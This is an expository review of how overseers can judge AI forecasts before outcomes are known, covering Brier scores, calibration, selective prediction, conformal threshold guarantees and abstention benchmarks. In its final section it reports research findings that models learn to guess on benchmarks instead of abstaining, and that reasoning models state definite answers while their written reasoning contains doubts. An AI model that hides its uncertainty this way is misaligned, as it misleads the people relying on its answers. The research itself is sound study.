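# Observable features that predict when an AI system's forecasts can be trusted

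## What it means to trust a forecast before the outcome is known

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of almost any future event described in words. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. Researchers and companies have built forecasting systems around these models. These systems often search the web, combine several models' answers, and apply a statistical correction at the end. The final probability is the system's self-reported forecast. The question's resolution is the moment when the outcome becomes known and the forecast can be scored.

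The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is 1 if the event happens and I_t is the information available at time t. The question resolves at a later time τ, and a person who wants to use the forecast has to act between t and τ. Suppose a hospital group must order flu vaccine by November, and an AI system puts the chance of a severe season at 30%. Nobody will know until spring whether the season was severe, and even then one season is weak evidence about whether 30% was a good estimate. The overseer, meaning whoever decides whether to rely on the forecast, has to decide before the outcome is known.

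*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a system's past record may not be enough to show whether its new forecasts can be trusted. Researchers can ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet, but the model may have seen the answers in its training data. New kinds of event, such as the paper's example of pandemic questions before 2020, have no suitable past to draw on. The long-range questions that matter most for decisions resolve too late to help.

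A track record is also an average over many questions. The best AI forecasters of 2026 are close to expert humans on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, but an overseer still has to decide which questions to rely on them for. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that predictive ability varied sharply with the domain and even with the framing of the prompt. The overseer therefore needs a feature that is visible at the moment of decision and tends to accompany good forecasts, though defining "good" is the harder part of the problem.

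### Scoring a forecast once the answer is in

The standard measure of error is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

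The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times out of ten. On the modern scale, which is half the original one, those forecasts scored 0.095. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, and would score 0.21. That constant 30% is an example of a baseline, which is a simple alternative forecast used for comparison, such as a base rate, "no change" or a market price. The Brier skill score is one minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's, here 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55. A skill score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. The excess error is the forecaster's score minus the baseline's, here −0.115.

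As Brier noticed, the example relies on a figure nobody has in advance, that it will rain on exactly three occasions out of ten. In practice the forecaster would take the figure from climate records, and if the records gave 20%, the baseline would score 0.22. The choice hardly matters here, but an overseer can only use a baseline that exists before the question resolves.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and averaging the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. If 60 of 100 forecasts are at 80% and 42 of those events happen, the observed frequency is 70% and the gap is 10 points. If the other 40 are at 30% and 14 of those events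 happen, the gap is 5 points. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. For questions with a right answer, the same calculation uses confidence in place of probability and the share of correct answers in place of the share of events that happen.

Discrimination depends only on how forecasts are ranked. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct forecast has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A forecast may count as correct simply for being on the right side of 50%. If three correct forecasts have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct forecast has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Forecasting papers also apply AUROC to the probabilities themselves, to measure how often an event that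 happened had received a higher probability than one that did not. This second use is easy to confuse with the first, but it does not measure whether confidence tracks correctness.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a set of events, half with a 90% chance of happening and half with a 10% chance. A forecaster that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, since half of all the events happen, but its forecasts don't distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones.

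A forecast can also be less well calibrated but more useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, among them the eventual pope, and 0.5% to the other 95. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won and none of the rest did. Yet the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to about 0.0085, a skill score of 0.14, and anyone who had to prepare for the new pope would prefer the second forecast.

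### Why a small error does not show skill

Let an event have true probability p, and let the forecast be q. With probability p the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the forecast scores q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² gives

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, the part of the expected error that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Only the second term depends on the forecast. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) contains a proof of the same split for a whole population of cases, with averages in place of the single values.

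A poor forecast on an easy question can have a lower expected Brier score than a perfect forecast on a hard one. If the AI gives a 10% chance to an event whose true probability is 2%, it overstates the risk fivefold, yet its expected score is only 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.08² = 0.026. A forecast of 50% for a fair coin is perfect, but its expected score is 0.25, almost ten times higher. An overseer who trusted the forecasts with the lowest Brier scores would therefore trust the poor forecast over the perfect one.

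A forecast's Brier score can depend more on how predictable the event is than on how close the forecast is to the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calculates that missing the true probability by ten percentage points raises the expected score by only 0.01, where lower scores are better. If an event's true probability rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score rises by 0.07 even when the forecasts are perfect. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that were ten points too high had a median score of 0.064 in a population whose outcomes were largely predictable, while perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 in a less predictable population.

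Averages over mixed sets of questions have the same problem. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and none on the coin flips has an average error of about 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the 5% chance for the rare events but cuts the error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster's average error is about 0.10, which ranks higher.

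Measurements on real questions need reading in the same light. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet on future events, to six models without web search. On questions that resolved after June 2025 the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Against a constant 50% that looks respectable. But a forecaster who gave every question the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the best of the four, Claude Opus 4.1, had a skill score of about 0.15, and one small open model did worse than the constant. (Opus 4.1 is also the only one of the four whose listed training data ended before the test period.)

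Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sports. The model may know more about weather, or the weather questions may have had more lopsided outcomes, and the two raw scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Opus 4.1 is an older model and was working without search, so its scores don't show how well the systems of late 2026 forecast, but raw scores for those systems are just as hard to interpret.

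Comparison on the same questions gets around much of this. If a baseline forecast is b, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (b − p)², and when one subtracts it from the AI's, the irreducible uncertainty cancels:

expected excess error = (q − p)² − (b − p)².

Comparing an AI's forecasts with a baseline's on the same questions tests which are closer to the truth. A single outcome gives a very noisy estimate of the difference, so the comparison needs many questions, but a run of easy ones doesn't make the AI look better than it is.

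Nobody observes p itself. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) treats a model that gives the true probability of every individual case as a goal that is typically out of reach. Researchers can estimate only an average over similar cases. What counts as "irreducible" uncertainty also depends on what the forecaster can see. If a tossed coin is hidden under a cup, the probability of heads is 50% for most people in the room, but anyone who has peeked knows the result.

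Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split a forecast's error into three parts: miscalibration, information in the available evidence that the stated probability doesn't reflect, and uncertainty that remains given that evidence. For their forecaster who always says 50%, the total error of 0.25 consists of 0, 0.16 and 0.09 respectively. Correcting the stated probabilities afterwards can reduce only the miscalibration. Reducing the 0.16 requires a forecast that uses more of the available evidence, and reducing the 0.09 requires evidence the forecaster did not have. So a question that is hard for a model without search can be easy for one that reads that morning's news.

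### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

People who say they trust a forecast may mean that its error is likely to be small, that its probabilities match how often events happen (events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time), or that it improves on what they would otherwise have used. Meteorologists have long distinguished these qualities. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, lists them as accuracy, reliability and skill, and notes that forecasts may become more accurate simply because the weather is easier to forecast. The table shows how the three differ on idealised sets of events, with the overall frequency of each set as the baseline.

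| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Calibration gap | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on events that happen 2% of the time | 0.026 | 8 points | −0.33 |
| 50% on fair coins | 0.25 | none | 0 |
| 50% on an equal mix of 90% and 10% events | 0.25 | none | 0 |
| 80% and 20% on the same mix, the right way round | 0.10 | 10 points | 0.60 |

Which meaning matters depends on the decision. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%. An overseer who applies that rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the events to which the AI gives just over 10% happen only 2% of the time, each precaution returns on average a fifth of its cost, even if the AI's Brier score is good. An overseer who already has a market price or a base rate needs to know whether the AI adds anything to it. The working group's example of a forecast with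 high quality but little value is one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which nobody needs even though its error is small and its probabilities are calibrated.

Improvement is always measured against a particular baseline, and a forecast that is less accurate than the baseline can still be useful. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two did better than the market alone. For example, if the true chance is 60%, the market is at 50% and the AI says 75%, the AI is further off than the market, but their average of 62.5% is closer than either. Whether to replace a baseline is therefore a separate decision from whether to adjust it, and a feature may help with one but not the other.

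### Which features an overseer can see, and when

Some features are visible before anyone asks the AI for a forecast. The overseer knows the topic and the horizon, which is the time between forecast and resolution. Often there is a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in a set of comparable past cases, and sometimes a market price. Anyone can look these up, and the AI's answer doesn't affect them. Base rates and prices bear most directly on the irreducible uncertainty. If comparable events have happened 2% of the time, forecasting 2% should score about 0.02 without any AI. Only outcomes can show whether topic or horizon also identifies the questions on which an AI does better than such a figure.

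Other features become observable once the AI has answered, and any user who can query it can check them by asking more questions. One is agreement, which the overseer measures by asking the same question several times, or asking several models, and seeing how much the answers vary. Another is consistency across related questions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives a 50% chance that one candidate will be elected and a 70% chance that anybody else will. These add up to more than 100%, so the overseer can tell before the vote that they cannot both be right.

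In forecasting, a model's stated confidence, its own report of how sure it is, differs from the probability it gives. A model that says 50% for a fair coin can be fully confident in that forecast. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) express this difference by treating the event's probability as itself uncertain. Two of their example distributions have a mean of 60%, but one has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the other of 20. Both yield the same forecast, but an overseer would have reason to rely more heavily on the first. Dai and colleagues observe that most research on confidence in language models concerns tasks such as mathematics, where a perfect system would always be right and all doubt could in principle be removed. Results from that research may not carry over to events that depend partly on chance.

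The remaining features require access to the model's internals. A researcher who has the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, can record its internal activity as it makes a forecast and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from that activity. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public. Customers of a commercial service generally cannot, so many overseers have this evidence only if the developer chooses to supply it.

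Any of these features may pick out easy questions rather than good forecasts. Suppose an overseer has 200 resolved questions, and on half of them the AI's ten repeated answers are nearly the same. The AI's Brier score is 0.03 on that half and 0.20 on the rest, while forecasting the base rate scores 0.03 and 0.24. Accepting only the forecasts with close agreement gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk (average error on the accepted questions) of 0.03, but the base rate does equally well on those questions. The AI improved on the base rate only on the questions where its answers varied more.

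## The theory of accepting some predictions and declining others

An overseer who relies on some of an AI system's forecasts and sets the others aside is following a rule, even if it is unwritten. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1950s, at first for pattern-recognition machines, which sort inputs into categories and can decline to classify doubtful cases.

### Chow's rule

Chow described the best rule for such a machine in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty, c, the machine should refuse whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of a yes/no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and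 refuses in between. The decision depends only on where the probability falls relative to these thresholds, so the difference between 88% and 96% has no effect.

In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) derived the rule for squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. A forecaster should decline when the variance of the outcome exceeds the penalty for declining. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so at a penalty of 0.09, a forecaster who knows p should answer only when p is below 10% or above 90%.

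Chow's formulation requires a number for how bad it is to go without a forecast, which few overseers could give. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared it with two formulations that don't need this number. One caps the average error on accepted cases and accepts as many cases as possible. The other fixes the share of cases to accept and minimizes their average error. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to accept a case when its expected error is below some threshold, though cases exactly on the threshold may need a random draw. An overseer can therefore use a feature such as agreement between repeated answers even if it doesn't measure expected error, as long as it ranks questions correctly from lowest expected error to highest.

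The theory assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when its input probabilities contain errors. Suppose an AI gives 2% to an event whose true probability is 20%. The expected Brier score calculated from the AI's forecast is about 0.02, so a rule with a limit of 0.09 would accept the forecast. The expected score under the true probability is 0.16 + 0.18² ≈ 0.19, which is over the limit. A rule that relies on the AI's own probabilities is therefore least reliable when the AI is confident and wrong.

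### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its present vocabulary. Let g(x) be 1 if the rule accepts question x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ be the error on that question. Then

coverage = E[g(x)], and selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E stands for the average over all questions. Their definitions allow any error measure that stays between 0 and 1, so the Brier score qualifies.

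The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at each threshold. To draw it, researchers sort resolved questions from most to least trusted and accept them in that order. For example, 500 forecasts might be sorted by how closely the AI's repeated answers agreed, then split into five groups of 100 with mean Brier scores of 0.02, 0.06, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.25. Accepting only the first group gives a coverage of 20% and a selective risk of 0.02. Adding the second gives 40% and 0.04, and adding the remaining three in turn raises the risk to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13. If agreement had no connection with error, the curve would be roughly flat at 0.13. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

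Two systems are comparable only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model gets about 5% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

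El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the end of the curve where the selective risk is zero. They assumed that some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. A learner can then keep all the rules that fit its training examples and answer only where they all agree. Since the correct rule is among them, an accepted answer is never wrong. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases declined shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many rules there may be no such guarantee, and for some data even a simple linear classifier would have to decline everything. The assumption fails in forecasting because no rule calls every coin toss correctly, so even unanimous agreement doesn't rule out error.

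### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The curve describes questions that have already resolved. An overseer who picks the threshold that looks best on 500 old questions will probably see a higher error on new ones, partly because picking the best result favours thresholds that did well by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that accounts for this and can be applied to forecasts.

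1. Set aside resolved questions that played no part in building the system, and record the AI's forecast, the feature and the outcome for each.
2. Before looking at the outcomes, fix K candidate thresholds, a target α for the average error, and a tolerated chance δ that the guarantee fails.
3. For each threshold, count the n questions it accepts and compute their average error.
4. Add a margin to each average, large enough to allow for luck and for the number of thresholds tried.
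5. Among the thresholds whose average plus margin is at most α, keep the one with the largest coverage. If there is none, the target is out of reach for this system and this feature.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the questions are independent and that each error lies between 0 and 1:

margin = √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ divided among the K candidate thresholds, the chance that at least one of their bounds fails stays below δ, so the guarantee still holds for whichever threshold the overseer chooses.

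Suppose the overseer fixed a single threshold in advance, and the 200 resolved forecasts that it accepts have a mean Brier score of 0.06. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 400) = 0.087, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the average error on such questions is at most 0.147. If the overseer instead chose the threshold from 20 candidates, the margin grows to √(ln 400 / 400) = 0.122 and the bound to 0.182. Both bounds are below 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%, but the second is three times the observed average. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the errors, so the bound is loose when most errors are close to zero.

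In Dong and Shinnou's setting, an answer is either right or wrong, so they can also use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of errors and usually tighter. It does not apply to Brier scores, which are not limited to two values. Their proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, but the printed algorithm omits this division, even though it tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold. Anyone who copies the algorithm as printed will therefore choose a threshold that the proof does not cover.

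An earlier version of the procedure, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), worked well on images. It ranked a trained network's answers by the score the network gave its top choice, then searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which took only 13 trials for about 5,000 labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was wrong 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1% and a tolerated 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the network answered 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

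The guarantee holds for any feature the overseer uses, but a worthless feature gives low coverage or no acceptable threshold at all. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that how well a feature ranks questions is a separate matter from how much error a chosen threshold allows. The paper also describes Learn then Test, a related but more general procedure that runs a statistical test on each candidate setting and corrects for the number of tests.

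### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods replace the confidence margin with a smaller correction. They assume that the resolved questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had a language model answer each question several times and used the number of matching answers as its score. Their rule takes the lowest threshold λ at which

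(n/(n + 1)) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions and L(λ) is the share of them that the system both answered and got wrong. With 1,000 questions and a target of 5%, the rule permits up to 49 wrong answers. The correction is about 0.001, while Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 questions and a single threshold would be 0.039.

The smaller correction gives a weaker guarantee, because it holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration questions, and an overseer has just one set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability, but the most direct of these again needs a margin that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

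The error in L(λ) is also a share of all questions, including the declined ones. If the system in the example answered only 100 of the 1,000 questions and got 49 wrong, it would meet the 5% target even though 49% of its answers were wrong. A system that never answers would also meet the target, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes about a similar bound. An overseer who acts on accepted forecasts needs the selective risk, which is the error in L(λ) divided by the coverage.

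The selective risk is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that accepting another correct answer lowers the error rate and accepting a wrong one raises it, whereas the standard conformal theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction. To get around this, COIN, like Dong and Shinnou's method, puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate of the accepted answers. LEC instead rewrites the target as a condition on averages over all questions, which in effect requires that the share of questions with accepted but wrong answers not exceed α times the share with accepted answers.

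### What changes when the predictions are probabilities

When applied to Brier scores with a fixed penalty or a fixed target, all of these rules select easy questions by design. A well-informed forecaster's expected score is close to the irreducible uncertainty, p(1 − p), so the rules keep events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. They do not consider how well a simpler method would have done. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) is a current example for numerical series. It minimises the average squared error of the retained forecasts at a given coverage, with no baseline in the objective.

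The 500 forecasts from earlier show what this can hide. Suppose that forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.02, 0.06, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.23 on the same five groups. Accepting the groups in order gives these averages:

| Coverage | AI's selective risk | Base rate's error on the same questions | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
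| 80% | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

An overseer with a target of 0.04 would accept the first two groups, where the AI's forecasts are no better than the base rate, and decline the next two, where they improve on it most. The feature ranks the questions almost perfectly by error but poorly predicts where the AI helps.

Chow's rule can accommodate a baseline, because Cheng and colleagues let the penalty for declining vary by question. An overseer who declines the AI's forecast usually falls back on a baseline, and in that case the penalty is the baseline's expected error. Both forecasts face the same irreducible uncertainty, which cancels, so the rule accepts the AI's forecast wherever it is closer to the truth than the baseline. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasts on prediction-market questions, similarly frames the decision as a choice between forecasting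 directly, searching for information first, and deferring to the market price.

The true probability is still unknown, so the overseer has to estimate the excess error from resolved questions, and a useful guarantee requires many of them. A Brier score lies between 0 and 1, but the difference between two Brier scores lies between −1 and 1, which doubles Hoeffding's margin. For 200 accepted forecasts, the margin is 0.173 with one threshold and 0.245 with 20 candidate thresholds. If the AI scored 0.06 on them and the baseline 0.10, the observed excess error would be −0.04, but its upper bound with one threshold would be +0.133, so the AI could well be worse than the baseline. Lowering that bound to zero would take about 3,750 accepted forecasts.

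Narrowing the range of possible excess error makes the margin much smaller. If the rule accepts only forecasts within ten percentage points of the baseline, the excess error on any question stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The margin for 200 forecasts and one threshold is then 0.035, so an observed excess error of −0.04 is just enough for the guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the forecasts furthest from the baseline, which would change a decision most.

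Conformal abstention extends to raw Brier scores because accepting another forecast can never lower the total error. It doesn't extend directly to excess error, because accepting a forecast that beats the baseline lowers the total. Confidence bounds on a fixed list of thresholds remain valid for excess error because they don't require the total to move in only one direction.

### What the guarantees assume

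A threshold guarantee requires that the questions an overseer will accept resemble the ones that have resolved. Geifman and El-Yaniv could meet this requirement by randomly splitting one collection of images. A random split is impossible for a forecaster because its calibration questions come from the past and its new questions concern the future. Questions with short horizons also resolve first. After six months of operation, an overseer has outcomes only for questions with horizons of up to six months, but may need the guarantee for forecasts two years ahead. If the overseer waits for the longer questions to resolve, the developer may have replaced the model by then, and Dong and Shinnou's guarantee also requires the model to stay the same.

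*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its acceptance thresholds on held-out data but claims no formal guarantee when new questions differ from the old ones. This seems right for most forecasting, because the computed bound is guaranteed only if future questions are drawn in the same way as past ones.

The margins also assume that the outcomes are independent. Dong and Shinnou state their guarantee under exchangeability, but their proof treats the questions as independent draws, and exchangeability alone is not enough. If a single coin toss settled every question, the questions would be exchangeable, but 200 of them would carry no more information than one. Forecasting questions come in clusters with related outcomes. One election can decide dozens of questions about appointments, tariffs and exchange rates. Suppose the 200 forecasts in the example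 form 20 clusters of ten, and the errors within each cluster are identical. The effective sample is then 20, the margin is 0.274 and the bound rises from 0.147 to 0.334, which is worse than the score from always forecasting 50%.

A bound on the average risk also doesn't guarantee the same bound for each topic. The 200 forecasts could be excellent on elections and poor on epidemics. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses controlling risk within groups, which requires much more data. If the 200 forecasts are split into five topics of 40 questions each, the margin for each topic is 0.194.

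### When the forecaster chooses what to predict

One part of the theory requires none of these assumptions about how the data arise. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) consider a forecaster who sees a sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, such as daily records of whether it rained. The forecaster must predict the average of the next m numbers exactly once, and it chooses both m and when to predict. An adversary may have chosen the sequence to make prediction as hard as possible, but had to fix it before the forecaster started.

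Qiao and Valiant take their method from earlier work by Andrew Drucker. For a sequence of length 2^k, the forecaster picks one of the k scales 2, 4, 8, …, 2^k at random, and then picks a random block of that length. It watches the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will have the same average. The expected squared error is at most 1/k for every possible sequence.

Qiao and Valiant prove this by induction, but it also follows from the variance of the sequence. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. That variance is the sum of k parts, one for each scale, and each part is a quarter of the average squared difference between the two halves of a block at that scale. The k average squared differences therefore add up to at most 1, so the expected squared difference at a randomly chosen scale is at most 1/k. This means a sequence can vary a lot at some scales,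 such as days or years, but not at all of them.

If it rains every other day for 1,024 days (k = 10), the forecaster has a 1/10 chance of picking the shortest scale, where it predicts that tomorrow will be like today and has an error of 1. On any longer scale, both halves are rainy half the time, so the error is 0. The expected error is 0.1, which equals the bound.

The error shrinks extremely slowly as the sequence grows. The bound is about 0.05 after a million observations, and lowering it to 0.01 would require 2^100 observations, more than 10^30. No other method could do much better, because Qiao and Valiant construct random sequences of 2^k observations on which every forecaster has an expected error of at least 1/(64k).

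The forecaster must be free to choose both when to predict and how long a window to predict. Qiao and Valiant show that if it always predicts at the same time, always uses the same window length, or must predict the average of everything that remains, some sequence gives it an expected error of at least 1/64, however long the sequence is. For example, an adversary who knows the time of the prediction can toss a coin to decide whether all later numbers are 0 or all are 1. Most questions put to an AI system impose restrictions like these. The hospital group that has to order vaccine by November needs a forecast for this winter, and an accurate forecast for some other period would be no substitute. Qiao and Valiant's result also applies only to averages over a window, not to single events.

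A small error in this setting also doesn't demonstrate forecasting skill. The method has no model of rain and only repeats the last average, which is the "no change" baseline. All of its accuracy comes from the choice of time and window. An AI system that chooses its own questions and horizons could get a respectable Brier score in the same way, and only comparison with a baseline scored on the same questions would show this.

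Partial freedom over when to predict may not be enough either. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) studies forecasters who may predict only at certain times but can still choose the window. If the permitted times are evenly spaced, the error still shrinks as their number grows. If the gaps between them keep doubling, so that the forecaster can predict only after 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on observations, the worst-case error stays above a fixed level however long the sequence runs. This is because the stretch after each permitted time is longer than all the data seen so far, and the adversary can fill it with all zeros or all ones.

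## Abstention experiments on questions that already have answers

Most of the evidence on when a language model should decline to answer comes from questions whose answers are already known. A researcher can ask a model thousands of trivia or mathematics questions, grade every answer the same day, and see which features accompanied the mistakes. These experiments also show whether a model will, without outside help, decline to answer the questions it would get wrong.

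Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models optimised for such tests learn to guess when uncertain, as students do in a hard exam, instead of abstaining.

### Repeated answers as a sign of error

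A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Self-consistency, a technique from 2022, samples several chains of reasoning for a problem and returns the most common final answer. The share of samples that give that answer can serve as a confidence score. This works for numbers and other short answers, but it would treat "Paris" and "the French capital, Paris" as different answers.

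Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If a share p_k of the samples falls into group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If seven of ten answers name one city, two name a second and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Both scores are based on the idea that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but gives varying answers when it is making something up. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores therefore miss errors that a model makes every time. For example, a model that absorbed a popular misconception in training could give the same wrong answer all ten times.

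Zhang and colleagues tested semantic entropy on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When they withheld the answers whose words had the lowest average probability, 59% of them were wrong. When they instead withheld the same number of answers with the highest semantic entropy, 85% were wrong.

### Whether models decline unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of unaided abstention. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others rested on a false premise, depended on opinion or had no known answer. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted necessary information from ordinary problems. A model passed if it expressed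 uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. Another language model graded the responses, with 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.

Models abstained well on questions whose answers nobody knows but struggled with most other kinds. Size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on solvable problems, but its abstention on unsolvable ones stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) describing when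 to abstain improved abstention with little increase in needless refusals.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern on at least one task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports results for 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort lowered abstention, and three model sizes abstained at broadly similar rates.

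*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, yet still fail to abstain when it can't. An overseer may therefore be able to find a warning in a model's internal representations even when its answer is definite.

### Whether a higher penalty makes models more cautious

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and declining scores 0, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

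Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, that wrong answers would carry a penalty, which they varied up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference either.

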